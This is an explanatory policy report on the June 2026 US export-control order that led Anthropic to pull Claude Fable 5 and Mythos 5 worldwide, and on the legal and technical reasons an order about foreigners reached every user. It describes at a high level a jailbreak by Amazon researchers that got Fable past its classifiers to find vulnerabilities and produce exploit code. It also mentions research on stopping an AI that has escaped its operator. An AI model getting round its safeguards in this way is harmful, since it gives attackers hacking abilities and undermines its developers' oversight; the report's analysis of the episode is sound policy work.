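# When one state's order switches off an AI model worldwide

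## How can one country's order switch off an AI model everywhere?

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours the company switched both off for every customer worldwide, including Americans. Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July.

Both were frontier models, among the most capable AI models at the time. A state's restriction on an online service usually takes effect only within its borders. This one applied worldwide, although it covered only foreigners. *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026), an issue of Digital Watch's digital policy newsletter, took the episode as a sign that access to powerful models was becoming a governance decision, as was who has the authority to switch them off. A letter to a single company could reach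 so far for both legal and technical reasons, and the technical ones are easier to start with.

### How a hosted model reaches its users

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a legal analysis published three days after the order. Most leading developers therefore guard the weights closely and sell only access to the model.

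A model sold in this way is a hosted model. Its weights are stored on clusters of specialised chips in data centres that the provider owns or rents. A user's request travels over the internet to one of these clusters, where the chips run it through the weights (a step called inference) and send back an answer. The user never receives a copy of the model, so the provider can end access just by no longer answering requests.

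The same clusters serve people in many countries. Anthropic's *Data residency*, a technical documentation page for business customers, describes the options available in October 2026. By default, requests used "global" routing and could run wherever Anthropic had capacity. The only alternative was to keep the computation inside the United States, at 1.1 times the standard price. Stored data could be kept only in the United States. So on its own platform, Anthropic had no French or Japanese edition that it could have left running while it shut down an American one.

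The routing setting controls where requests are processed. A firm in Lyon can pay for US-only processing, and an American customer on the default setting may get an answer from a data centre abroad, so the provider cannot infer a user's citizenship from the setting.

Many customers reach Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft instead. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company operates the service, and the customer's web address or profile determines the region where the model runs. Resale therefore adds regional access points and puts another company between the developer and the user, but users remain within reach of a US order because all three resellers are American too. When the US government lifted its controls, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) listed the three clouds among the places where the company still had to restore access.

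The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so other people can download them and run copies on machines the developer does not control. A government can order the developer to take down the file and close its own hosted version, but the copies that others already hold will keep working. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, expects the Chinese open-weight models Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi to tempt European buyers partly for this reason, and partly because they cost much less to run. Buyers without their own servers are less protected, because they must rent access from a host that some state can order to stop. They can, however, move to another host that runs the same model.

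### Home states and market states

A provider's home state is where it is incorporated and has its leadership and key staff. A market state is one where the provider has users but not its headquarters. Both can give the provider orders, but they differ a good deal in what they can do if it refuses.

A market state can fine the provider or bar it from the market. Being barred costs the provider at most what it expects to earn there. If a mid-sized country demands a change that would spoil the model for users everywhere, and the change would cost the provider more than that country's customers are worth, the sensible response is to leave the country and carry on elsewhere. The order then affects the model only in that country.

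Leaving the home state is much harder. Its courts can reach the company's executives, engineers, bank accounts and offices, and it issues licences that parts of the business legally need. A company that moved abroad would have to take its model's weights along, and the state can forbid that with an export control, a law that requires a government licence before certain technology goes abroad or to foreign persons. Such a control can also affect the company's own staff. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights alone would not cover ordinary users, who never receive them, but would cover Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, perhaps including researchers the company would need to repair the flaw that worried the government.

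The two categories overlap in some cases. A market state where the provider has a subsidiary or a data centre can seize those assets, and a few markets are so large that no provider would willingly give them up. Cloud companies also have home states, so a European model that runs on American-owned servers is indirectly exposed to American orders.

Most governments are market states for every frontier model they use. To become a home state, according to Digital Watch, a country would need chips, data centres, energy, skilled researchers, capital and access to global supply chains. Few have all of these, and Digital Watch concludes that many governments are choosing between better and worse forms of dependence. Governments can try to make that dependence more bearable by asking for guarantees of access, but when Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, sought them in Washington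 that summer, he got none, by Reiners's account.

### Three meanings of "kill switch"

Within days of the June order, people were calling it a kill switch, and by the autumn US lawmakers were proposing kill switches for quite different purposes. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) criticize these proposals for leaving it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Some of the confusion comes from the phrase, which people use for an order to stop a model, an order to deny certain people access to one, and a technical means of stopping one.

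A government that orders a model stopped considers the model itself dangerous. The order succeeds when the model no longer runs for anyone, whatever their nationality. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Congressman Ted Lieu drafted in July 2026, would let the US secretary of homeland security give such an order after a serious incident, such as one in which a model's unintended conduct killed ten or more people or caused at least $100 million in damage.

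An order to deny a model to certain people treats those people, or what they might do with the model, as the danger. If it works as written, everyone else can keep using the model. The June directive was this kind of order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an instruction to suspend access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign staff. That wording did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans.

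To switch a model off, someone has to operate a technical mechanism, whether or not a state has ordered it. In *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) stress that such mechanisms can exist at many levels, from the chips up to the network, and that the party controlling one need not be the model's developer. Each level can be shut off narrowly or broadly. For example, an engineer can block one internet address or many, and disconnect a single chip or a whole data centre. Lieu's bill would similarly require large providers to be able to suspend one account as well as shut the model down.

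A government may have the authority to stop an AI system but lack the means to do it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examined cutting the electricity to a system that had escaped its operator, and found that no US federal or state official could lawfully do it fast enough. Officials might not know where the system was running, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. The paper also criticises current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system, with too little on how anyone would carry out the decision.

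None of those obstacles arises when the model is hosted and the provider cooperates, as in June. The government ordered Anthropic to deny access, and Anthropic complied by stopping the model altogether. Outsiders could not distinguish the result from that of an order to stop it. Rozenshtein therefore calls the practical effect a "global kill switch", which is more careful than calling the order itself one.

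A diplomatic quarrel over the "kill switch" is also partly about which meaning is intended. In July Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats, in a cable that Reuters reviewed and reported in The Jerusalem Post, to answer foreign critics that pausing narrow uses was not a kill switch and that the government had no "magic button". Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, had already concluded that the US "holds a real 'kill-switch'" and is willing to use it. Rubio was right that nobody in Washington can turn Claude off directly, but a letter from Washington was enough to make the company do it, so Grudler was right about US power. Reiners calls the European fears overblown for a different reason, arguing that the June order was a kneejerk response to a reported security flaw, made with the only tool available, and that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies would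 have less self-destructive ways to do it. That is a fair point about motive, but it is less reassuring about what the US can do, since a customer in Madrid still lost the model.

### When an order about some users reaches all of them

An order to stop a hosted model will work worldwide if the state can make the provider obey. An order to deny the model to some people should leave other users unaffected. It would lead to a worldwide withdrawal, the removal of a model from all users everywhere regardless of what the order literally required, only if three conditions all hold: the state can make the provider obey, the provider cannot separate the users the order covers from the rest, and delay or error would harm the provider more than switching the model off.

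Usually only a provider's home state has enough power over it to make it switch off a model everywhere. If a state without that power gives the order, the provider can refuse or leave that country's market without affecting users elsewhere.

A provider can cut off only some of its users if it can tell which ones an order covers. Providers usually know a customer's billing address and can estimate a request's country from its internet address, so Anthropic could have complied, if imperfectly, with an order that named a country. An order that names a nationality is harder to follow because neither address reveals nationality. A Canadian may live in Texas, and an American may be travelling in Spain. Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Limiting access to a short list of known customers is far easier, and a set of US organisations got Mythos 5 back first,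 with the government's approval, on 26 June.

A provider that cannot perfectly separate barred users from permitted ones could still use an imperfect filter, and whether it does so depends on cost. Let *B* be the provider's daily income from permitted users. Income from barred users doesn't count, because the provider loses it either way. Let *P* be the daily penalty the provider expects if it uses the imperfect filter and some barred users get through. As long as *P* is greater than *B*, switching the model off for everyone costs less. If a reliable filter takes *T* days to build, the outage costs the provider *B* × *T*.

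In *P*, a provider that wrongly admits a foreigner has broken the law, and may have done so thousands of times by the end of the first evening, whereas one that wrongly blocks an American has only annoyed a customer. A company will therefore block too many people whenever it is in doubt, and it was in doubt about the nationality of nearly every user.

Fines alone would not always make *P* high enough. The steepest penalty in Lieu's bill, for defying an emergency order, is $20 million a day, or about $7.3 billion a year. A provider that earned more than this from its permitted users would come out ahead by paying the fine. The home state's other threats, against licences and staff, are harder to treat as a running expense. *B* leaves out most of the harm a shutdown does to the world. Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people, and their lost work affects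 *B* only to the extent that they stop paying or go elsewhere. The company's other models stayed on throughout, so many customers could use those instead, which further reduced the company's loss from switching off the recalled model.

The amount of notice may matter most. The June order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect at once, so every day spent building a filter was a day of outage. If the order had given the company enough notice to build the filter while the models ran, in principle no permitted user would have lost access. A government that believes the danger is immediate will not want to give that notice, and the dispute over the June order was largely about whether the danger was immediate.

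## What happened to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026?

Ten days before the US government told Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals, President Trump signed an executive order that made cooperation over new models voluntary for developers. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to design a framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer that took part could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. Trump also specified that this part of the order did not authorise compulsory licences. The framework was not due until early August, so Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow when it launched its two models on 9 June.

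### The launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, used classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations using the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. The programme had begun in April with an earlier Mythos model. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access through the programme by early June.

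Glasswing had already strained relations with Washington. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Anthropic cut off one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it had threatened export controls over the matter, while a source close to Anthropic says the company acted without any threat. The Post also reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, some officials wanted emergency controls before they had heard of any flaw in Fable.

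Accounts differ on whether the government approved the launch. Anthropic told Axios that it had explicit approval. A source close to the company said only that Anthropic had given notice several times and the government had not objected (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Administration officials complained that the company had failed to "honor" the executive order and had released Fable knowing that someone could get past its safeguards. The order created no power to approve or refuse a launch, so even explicit approval would have given Anthropic little protection.

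### How Amazon's report reached the White House

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, were among the first to test Fable's defences. They found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

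Amazon told Anthropic about the finding first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials during a call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan. The officials suggested he take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including those of other companies.

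Other accounts differ in details. A Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, dates Jassy's discussion with officials to Friday. Axios heard that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

It is unclear how much weight the government gave these calls. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role, and that he attributed the evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's model-testing office. The order came barely a day after Jassy's call, so any government tests of the bypass itself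 that informed the decision must have been quick, although officials had been worrying about Mythos for weeks.

### The hours of 12 June

The 90-minute deadline mentioned in several reports preceded the order and was not one of its terms. Officials told Axios that they had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time in which the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing a "national security threat" without further details. On that account, the deadline expired at about 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before the company received anything in writing. Herrera and Nolan also place the ultimatum before the export controls.

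Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and took effect at once. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a given export. Anthropic had to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to a foreign person anywhere (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). "Foreign person" covers individuals who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, and organisations incorporated abroad.

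Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in the Miami Herald, 2026). Anthropic complained that he gave no details of the danger. Lawyers soon questioned whether export law extended this far, and one customer sued.

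Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Other Claude models, such as Opus 4.8, kept running.

The government may have wanted the worldwide withdrawal. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives a US official's account of two calls that day between Lutnick and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In the first, Lutnick, acting at Trump's direction, told Amodei that a letter was coming. Amodei called back that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

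This comes from one unnamed official, speaking about three weeks later, but it fits the 1 p.m. demand to take the models down, which had nothing to do with nationality. If the official is right, Lutnick used an order about foreigners to stop the models altogether. The stated ground, foreign military intelligence, fits the wording of the order better than it fits that goal.

### Was the bypass dangerous?

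David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, put the administration's case on X the next day. According to the summary of his post in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails that separated the consumer product from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the control "reluctantly" only after he refused. It wanted to lift the control as soon as Anthropic had patched the flaw. Sacks rejected the company's description of the bypass as minor. He argued that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so a bypass that lets people operate it should be considered serious.

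Anthropic's first statement, on the night of the withdrawal, described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to review some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic had seen turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. By 30 June the company had reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and it gave a fuller account that included the exploit demonstration. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

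Most outside specialists sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic has the better case on the narrow question of what the Amazon researchers got from Fable. It named the models it tested, so others with the report can repeat the comparison. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but the article does not include the results. If Kimi, an open-weight model, could do the same work, attackers could still get from it whatever they lost when Fable was withdrawn.

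The administration's worry went beyond the report's contents. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none had reached Mythos's level. On this view, the main concern is whether someone who has partly bypassed Fable's safeguards can bypass them fully. It hardly matters that GPT-5.5 can perform the same demonstration, because bypassing its safeguards does not give anyone Mythos's capabilities.

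Anthropic's answer rests on how it sets its classifiers, which block clearly harmful requests and also, as a safety margin, a wide range of requests that are probably innocent. Anthropic says the Amazon technique reached one behaviour in this margin and exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Before the launch, testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and had found none. That is decent evidence that the harmful abilities were still hard to reach, but it doesn't prove that nobody would reach them, and Anthropic itself had said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

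The charge that Amodei refused to fix the flaw is partly a matter of wording. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic initially maintained that the issue was not real and that it would do nothing. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve it. Security experts told the Financial Times that a fix of this kind takes weeks, so with 90 minutes to act, Anthropic could satisfy the government only by withdrawing the model. By both sides' accounts, it did not withdraw the model until the letter came. It evidently argued about the flaw's severity first, and officials took the argument for a refusal.

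According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor cited a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the Fable bypass. The suspicion, which rests on anonymous sources, would help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, when the safeguards the Amazon researchers had bypassed were Fable's.

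### Eighteen days of negotiation

By Sunday 14 June, senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse two days later, with officials reportedly demanding guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security researchers consider impossible for any current model. By 18 June, Politico was reporting work on a deal that would restore access and set up a joint way of judging future bypasses, which suggests that the government had moved away from that demand.

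Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who could go through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists, did much of the work. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the company at first wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate, and it had to make more. Anthropic mentions no such rejection and reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true if CAISI thought highly of the safeguards but still wanted this particular gap closed. Each source has an interest in how the story is told, and neither account is in CAISI's own words.

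Lutnick first eased the restrictions in a letter to Brown on 26 June, which allowed more than 100 US companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. The letter dropped the licence requirement for the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Two weeks earlier, Lutnick had restricted access by nationality. Access to Mythos 5 now depended on the employer, so a French engineer at a listed company could use the model without a licence.

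But the list was shorter than Glasswing's membership and consisted of US institutions. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left the controls on Fable 5 as they were. For about four days, the public, including Americans, still could not use Fable 5, even though it had more safeguards than the version available to selected organisations.

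On the evening of 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day, but Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Although Anthropic no longer needed a licence, it said it was still coordinating with the government on extending access to the remaining Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. Axios reported on 3 July that it was uncertain when and how organisations in allied countries would get Anthropic's models.

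### The terms of the return

The one change users would notice is a new classifier, which Anthropic trained with the government's involvement. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, Anthropic says, the model may still provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

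This fallback had been part of Fable since the launch, and it fits poorly with the government's alarm. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the exploit demonstration, so the new classifier may send a blocked request to a model that can fulfil it. That makes sense if the purpose was to keep attackers away from abilities only Mythos has, but much less sense if the code in Amazon's report was itself the danger.

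Anthropic's promises about future models may matter more than the classifier. When a new model materially advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, the company will give designated agencies early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to work with government testers. It will also notify officials of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, share its threat reports with them before publication, and reserve computing power for government testing and research. Anthropic also promised to monitor reports of new bypasses around the clock, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating their severity.

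Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw, has a shorter list of Anthropic's commitments. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

Neither side's account of the settlement includes a nationality check. Anthropic announced Fable's return to "users globally" and listed no new identity test, and none of the three commitments in Lutnick's letter concerns citizenship. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* said it was unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. Anthropic didn't need to prevent it, because without the licence requirement foreigners could use the model as freely as Americans. The government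 had imposed a restriction on foreigners and lifted it in exchange for better safeguards on everyone's use. This is further reason to think it really objected to the model's safeguards, whoever the user was.

Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Other developers had already begun to adjust. On 26 June, the day of the first letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. Such cooperation was still formally voluntary under the executive order that the administration cited. In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the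 dissemination of the models" if they didn't come forward.

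## Why did an order about foreign nationals cut off everyone?

Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide mainly because it had no quick way to tell which users Lutnick's letter covered. That may not be the whole reason, because some American customers who would have been fairly easy to identify also lost access.

### Who could still use the models

The letter's wording was wider than the ban on foreigners that most reports described. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, Anthropic needed a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Read literally, this covered even a US citizen working in Madrid, because Madrid is a destination outside the United States. Anthropic's statement that night mentioned only foreign nationals, and a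 ban limited to them would have let that citizen keep using the models.

Nationality alone also did not determine who could lawfully use Fable 5. Besides citizens and permanent residents, the order exempted refugees and people with asylum, whom the export rules treat like citizens, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A Syrian refugee in Detroit could therefore have used the model lawfully, while a Canadian colleague on a work visa could not.

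Employers can get this wrong even when they have the paperwork. In the suit Wilson Sonsini was commenting on, the Justice Department accused SpaceX of turning away refugees and asylees because the company thought export rules required it to. The department later dropped the case.

### What a location filter would miss

Blocking every internet address outside the United States would have been quick. The table compares such a filter with the order.

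| User | Did the order cover them? | Would the filter block them? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | No | No |
| Brazilian permanent resident in Miami | No | No |
| Indian engineer on a work visa in Seattle | Yes | No |
| German in Berlin | Yes | Yes |
| German in Berlin, connecting through a server in New York | Yes | No |
| US citizen in Madrid | Yes on the letter's wording, no on Anthropic's summary | Yes |
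| US citizen in Ohio whose employer routes traffic through London | No | Yes |

The engineer in Seattle is the hard case. Like her, well over ten million people in the United States are neither citizens nor permanent residents, including students, workers on temporary visas and people without papers. A location filter would let nearly all of them through. It would also shut out the several million Americans who live abroad, whether or not the order required it.

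Payment details and phone numbers don't solve this problem. A bank card shows where someone has an account, and a phone number shows which country's network issued it. A student from Seoul may get an American card and number within a week of arriving in Boston, and an American who retires to Portugal may no longer have either. Combining these clues would give a better guess about where a person lives, but would reveal very little about their citizenship or visa status.

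### Where a request loses its user

Suppose a Canadian software developer in Toronto wants to use Fable 5 through her own consumer account. Anthropic sees a Canadian address and probably a Canadian payment card, which is enough to block her under the order's location test. If she moves to Boston on a work visa, her account soon looks like any other Boston resident's.

She may instead use her employer's account. Legion, a US company that makes software for litigators, has developers in this position. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, in its suit challenging the order, told a federal court that its staff include Canadian nationals working from Canada. Anthropic's customer is the American company, and a request through Anthropic's programming interface carries a key, a string of characters that identifies the account. If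 ten developers share the key, Anthropic cannot tell which of them are Canadian.

Legion can. If the government had put the duty on employers, many could have complied after some work with their personnel files. In *Thought for the week*, the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh advised US companies to do this work in advance, in case a developer could one day keep serving "U.S. nationals working for U.S. customers".

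Employers know less when the model is built into a product. Suppose the developer's company sells a tool to a law firm in Chicago, and an Irish lawyer there types a question. The tool's server in Virginia adds its own instructions and passes the question to Anthropic under the software company's key. Anthropic sees an American company and an American server, while the software company sees a law firm. Only the firm knows that its lawyer is Irish, and it may not know which AI model it is using. Some products automatically adopt the newest model, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns, so a business could have been using Fable 5 without anyone there choosing it.

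If the software company buys Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon also holds the customer record, so Anthropic would need Amazon's help even to learn which company was calling. That puts the user three businesses away from Anthropic, which received Lutnick's letter.

Automated agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, raise a further difficulty. An agent might work through a list of software bugs overnight, sending the model hundreds of requests with nobody at a keyboard, and post the results on a page that the whole team reads, including a foreign colleague. Greenberg Traurig thinks a company's duties could extend to foreign staff who use a controlled model indirectly, including when company systems send requests for them automatically. If that is right, checking who logs in would not be enough, and someone would also have to control who reads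 the answers. Lawyers dispute whether export law reaches this far, but Anthropic had to decide how to respond before anyone had argued the point in court.

### The people who run the service

Anthropic did know the citizenship status of one group, its own employees, because US employers must check each new hire's right to work. The order covered the foreign nationals among them, and the company could presumably have listed them that evening.

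The company would have had trouble running its models without the employees the order covered. Axios reported that many of its foreign-born workers needed access to the models. Some of those workers will be citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover, but it probably covered many of them. A hosted model needs people to monitor it around the clock, repair faults and investigate misuse, and some of this work means handling the model directly. According to Mayer Brown, on a broad reading of the letter, a foreign employee who merely maintained the infrastructure could trigger the licence requirement. So even a version of Fable 5 for Americans only would have needed staff whom the order allowed to work on it.

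Anthropic's older models kept running throughout, so the company was not short of engineers in general. But an engineer on a visa who could repair Opus 4.8 on Saturday morning could not lawfully repair Fable 5. Anthropic has not said publicly how many people were in that position, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem was.

Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted the staff for Mythos 5 in the same sentence as the first customers, so he evidently thought the staff mattered. He did not exempt them for Fable 5.

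### The checks Anthropic already had

Before the order, Anthropic already restricted who could use Claude, mostly by country. It offers its services only in supported places, and its help page *Identity verification on Claude* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban. This keeps out most people in China, for example, but it has the usual faults of a location filter.

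In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving businesses majority-owned by entities from countries such as China, wherever those businesses operate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). Previously, a subsidiary in Singapore could have bought services that its parent in Shenzhen could not. The rule doesn't consider employees' nationality, so it permits service to a Chinese citizen at a Texan company but not to an American at the California office of a Chinese-owned one.

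Identity checks came closest to what the order required. Anthropic had begun asking some users for a photo of a government ID, such as a passport or driver's licence, and sometimes a live selfie. The contractor Persona handles the check, which usually takes less than five minutes. When Anthropic updated its privacy policy to cover these checks, some users suspected that it was preparing to admit only Americans to Fable 5. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* quotes an Anthropic engineer who denied any connection and said the change affected only "a small subset of users". The dates support the denial, since Anthropic updated the policy on 8 June, four days before the order, and had announced its work with Persona in April.

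The checks would not have identified most permitted users anyway. Gizmodo notes that in most states a driver's licence does not show citizenship, and foreigners on visas can get one. A foreign passport doesn't show that its holder is barred, because the holder may be a permanent resident. A US passport proves citizenship, but about half of Americans don't have one, and no document shows who will use the account after the check. The new terms also applied only to consumer accounts. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* excludes its business plans and developer platform, where a request is hardest to trace to a person.

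### What a nearly perfect filter could cost

Even a very good nationality check would have left Anthropic exposed to penalties. If the company had 150 million foreign accounts and the check caught 99.9% of them, it would still have missed 150,000. Both the account total and the catch rate are hypothetical.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the maximum civil penalty at $300,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. By 2025 adjustments for inflation had raised the first figure to $374,474. If each account that got through counted as one violation, the maximum would be

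150,000 × $374,474 ≈ $56 billion.

This is about fourteen times Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026, which was $3.9 billion according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The total would be higher if the government counted every request separately.

If the company earned $50 billion a year from all its products, or about $137 million a day, losing all of that revenue for 18 days would have cost it about $2.5 billion. The real loss from the shutdown must have been far smaller, because the other models stayed on and the order would have taken away the foreign customers' share anyway. A tenth of that figure, $250 million, seems a more sensible guess. On these numbers, a fine of even half of one per cent of the maximum would cost the company more than the outage.

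The actual fine would probably have been far below $56 billion, because the Commerce Department settles most cases for much less than the maximum and is more lenient with companies that report their own violations. In 2023 it fined Seagate, a maker of hard drives, $300 million for sales to the Chinese company Huawei, and called this the largest penalty of its kind its export bureau had ever imposed. A fine of that size would be close to the guessed cost of the outage. If Anthropic had had a filter ready and had risked only a fine, running the filter would have been a defensible gamble.

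The rules on fault made that gamble worse. In civil export cases, the government does not have to prove that a company knew of a violation or was careless. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld penalties on this basis in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), under an earlier export statute. If liability depended on carelessness, Anthropic could have avoided penalties for the 150,000 accounts its filter missed by showing that the filter was reasonable and the best available. Without that defence, each of those accounts counts as a violation, and the company's care affects only the size of the penalty the government seeks. Anthropic could reduce the number of violations with a better filter, but could eliminate them only by switching the model off.

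Criminal liability does require a wilful violation, as the US Department of Justice explains in a forfeiture complaint. That would normally protect a company that makes honest mistakes. But an executive who has received the letter, and whose own engineers say that one foreigner in a thousand will get through, may struggle to call the result a mistake. A court might well accept that running a careful filter is not a wilful breach, but Amodei would have had to take that chance within hours of receiving a letter that threatened prosecution.

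### Could Anthropic have kept its verified American customers?

The calculation assumes that the service stays open to everyone except the people it identifies as foreign. Anthropic could instead have closed the models to everyone, then readmitted those who proved they were entitled to use them. Foreigners could then have got in only with borrowed or forged documents. If one in 10,000 of the 150 million tried this and half succeeded, 7,500 would get through. The maximum fine would still be about $2.8 billion, but Anthropic could defend itself much more easily, since each violation would involve someone deceiving the company.

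So Anthropic could in principle have obeyed the order and still served some Americans, but it is less clear whether it could have done so in practice. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* calls the global cut-off "the path of least resistance" in one paragraph and "the only practical way to comply" in another. "The only practical way" is a reasonable description for the night of 12 June, when the order took effect at once, but "the path of least resistance" may be closer to the truth for the two and a half weeks that followed.

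Anthropic's explanation is mostly about time. Mayer Brown summarises the company as saying that it could not block foreigners alone "on short notice". By the second week the notice was no longer short, and Persona could already read US passports. Some business customers would have been even easier to screen. Many defence contractors, for example, already separate their staff by legal status to comply with arms export rules, and they could have certified which employees were allowed to use the model. Mythos 5 had only about 200 customers, so Anthropic could have telephoned each one.

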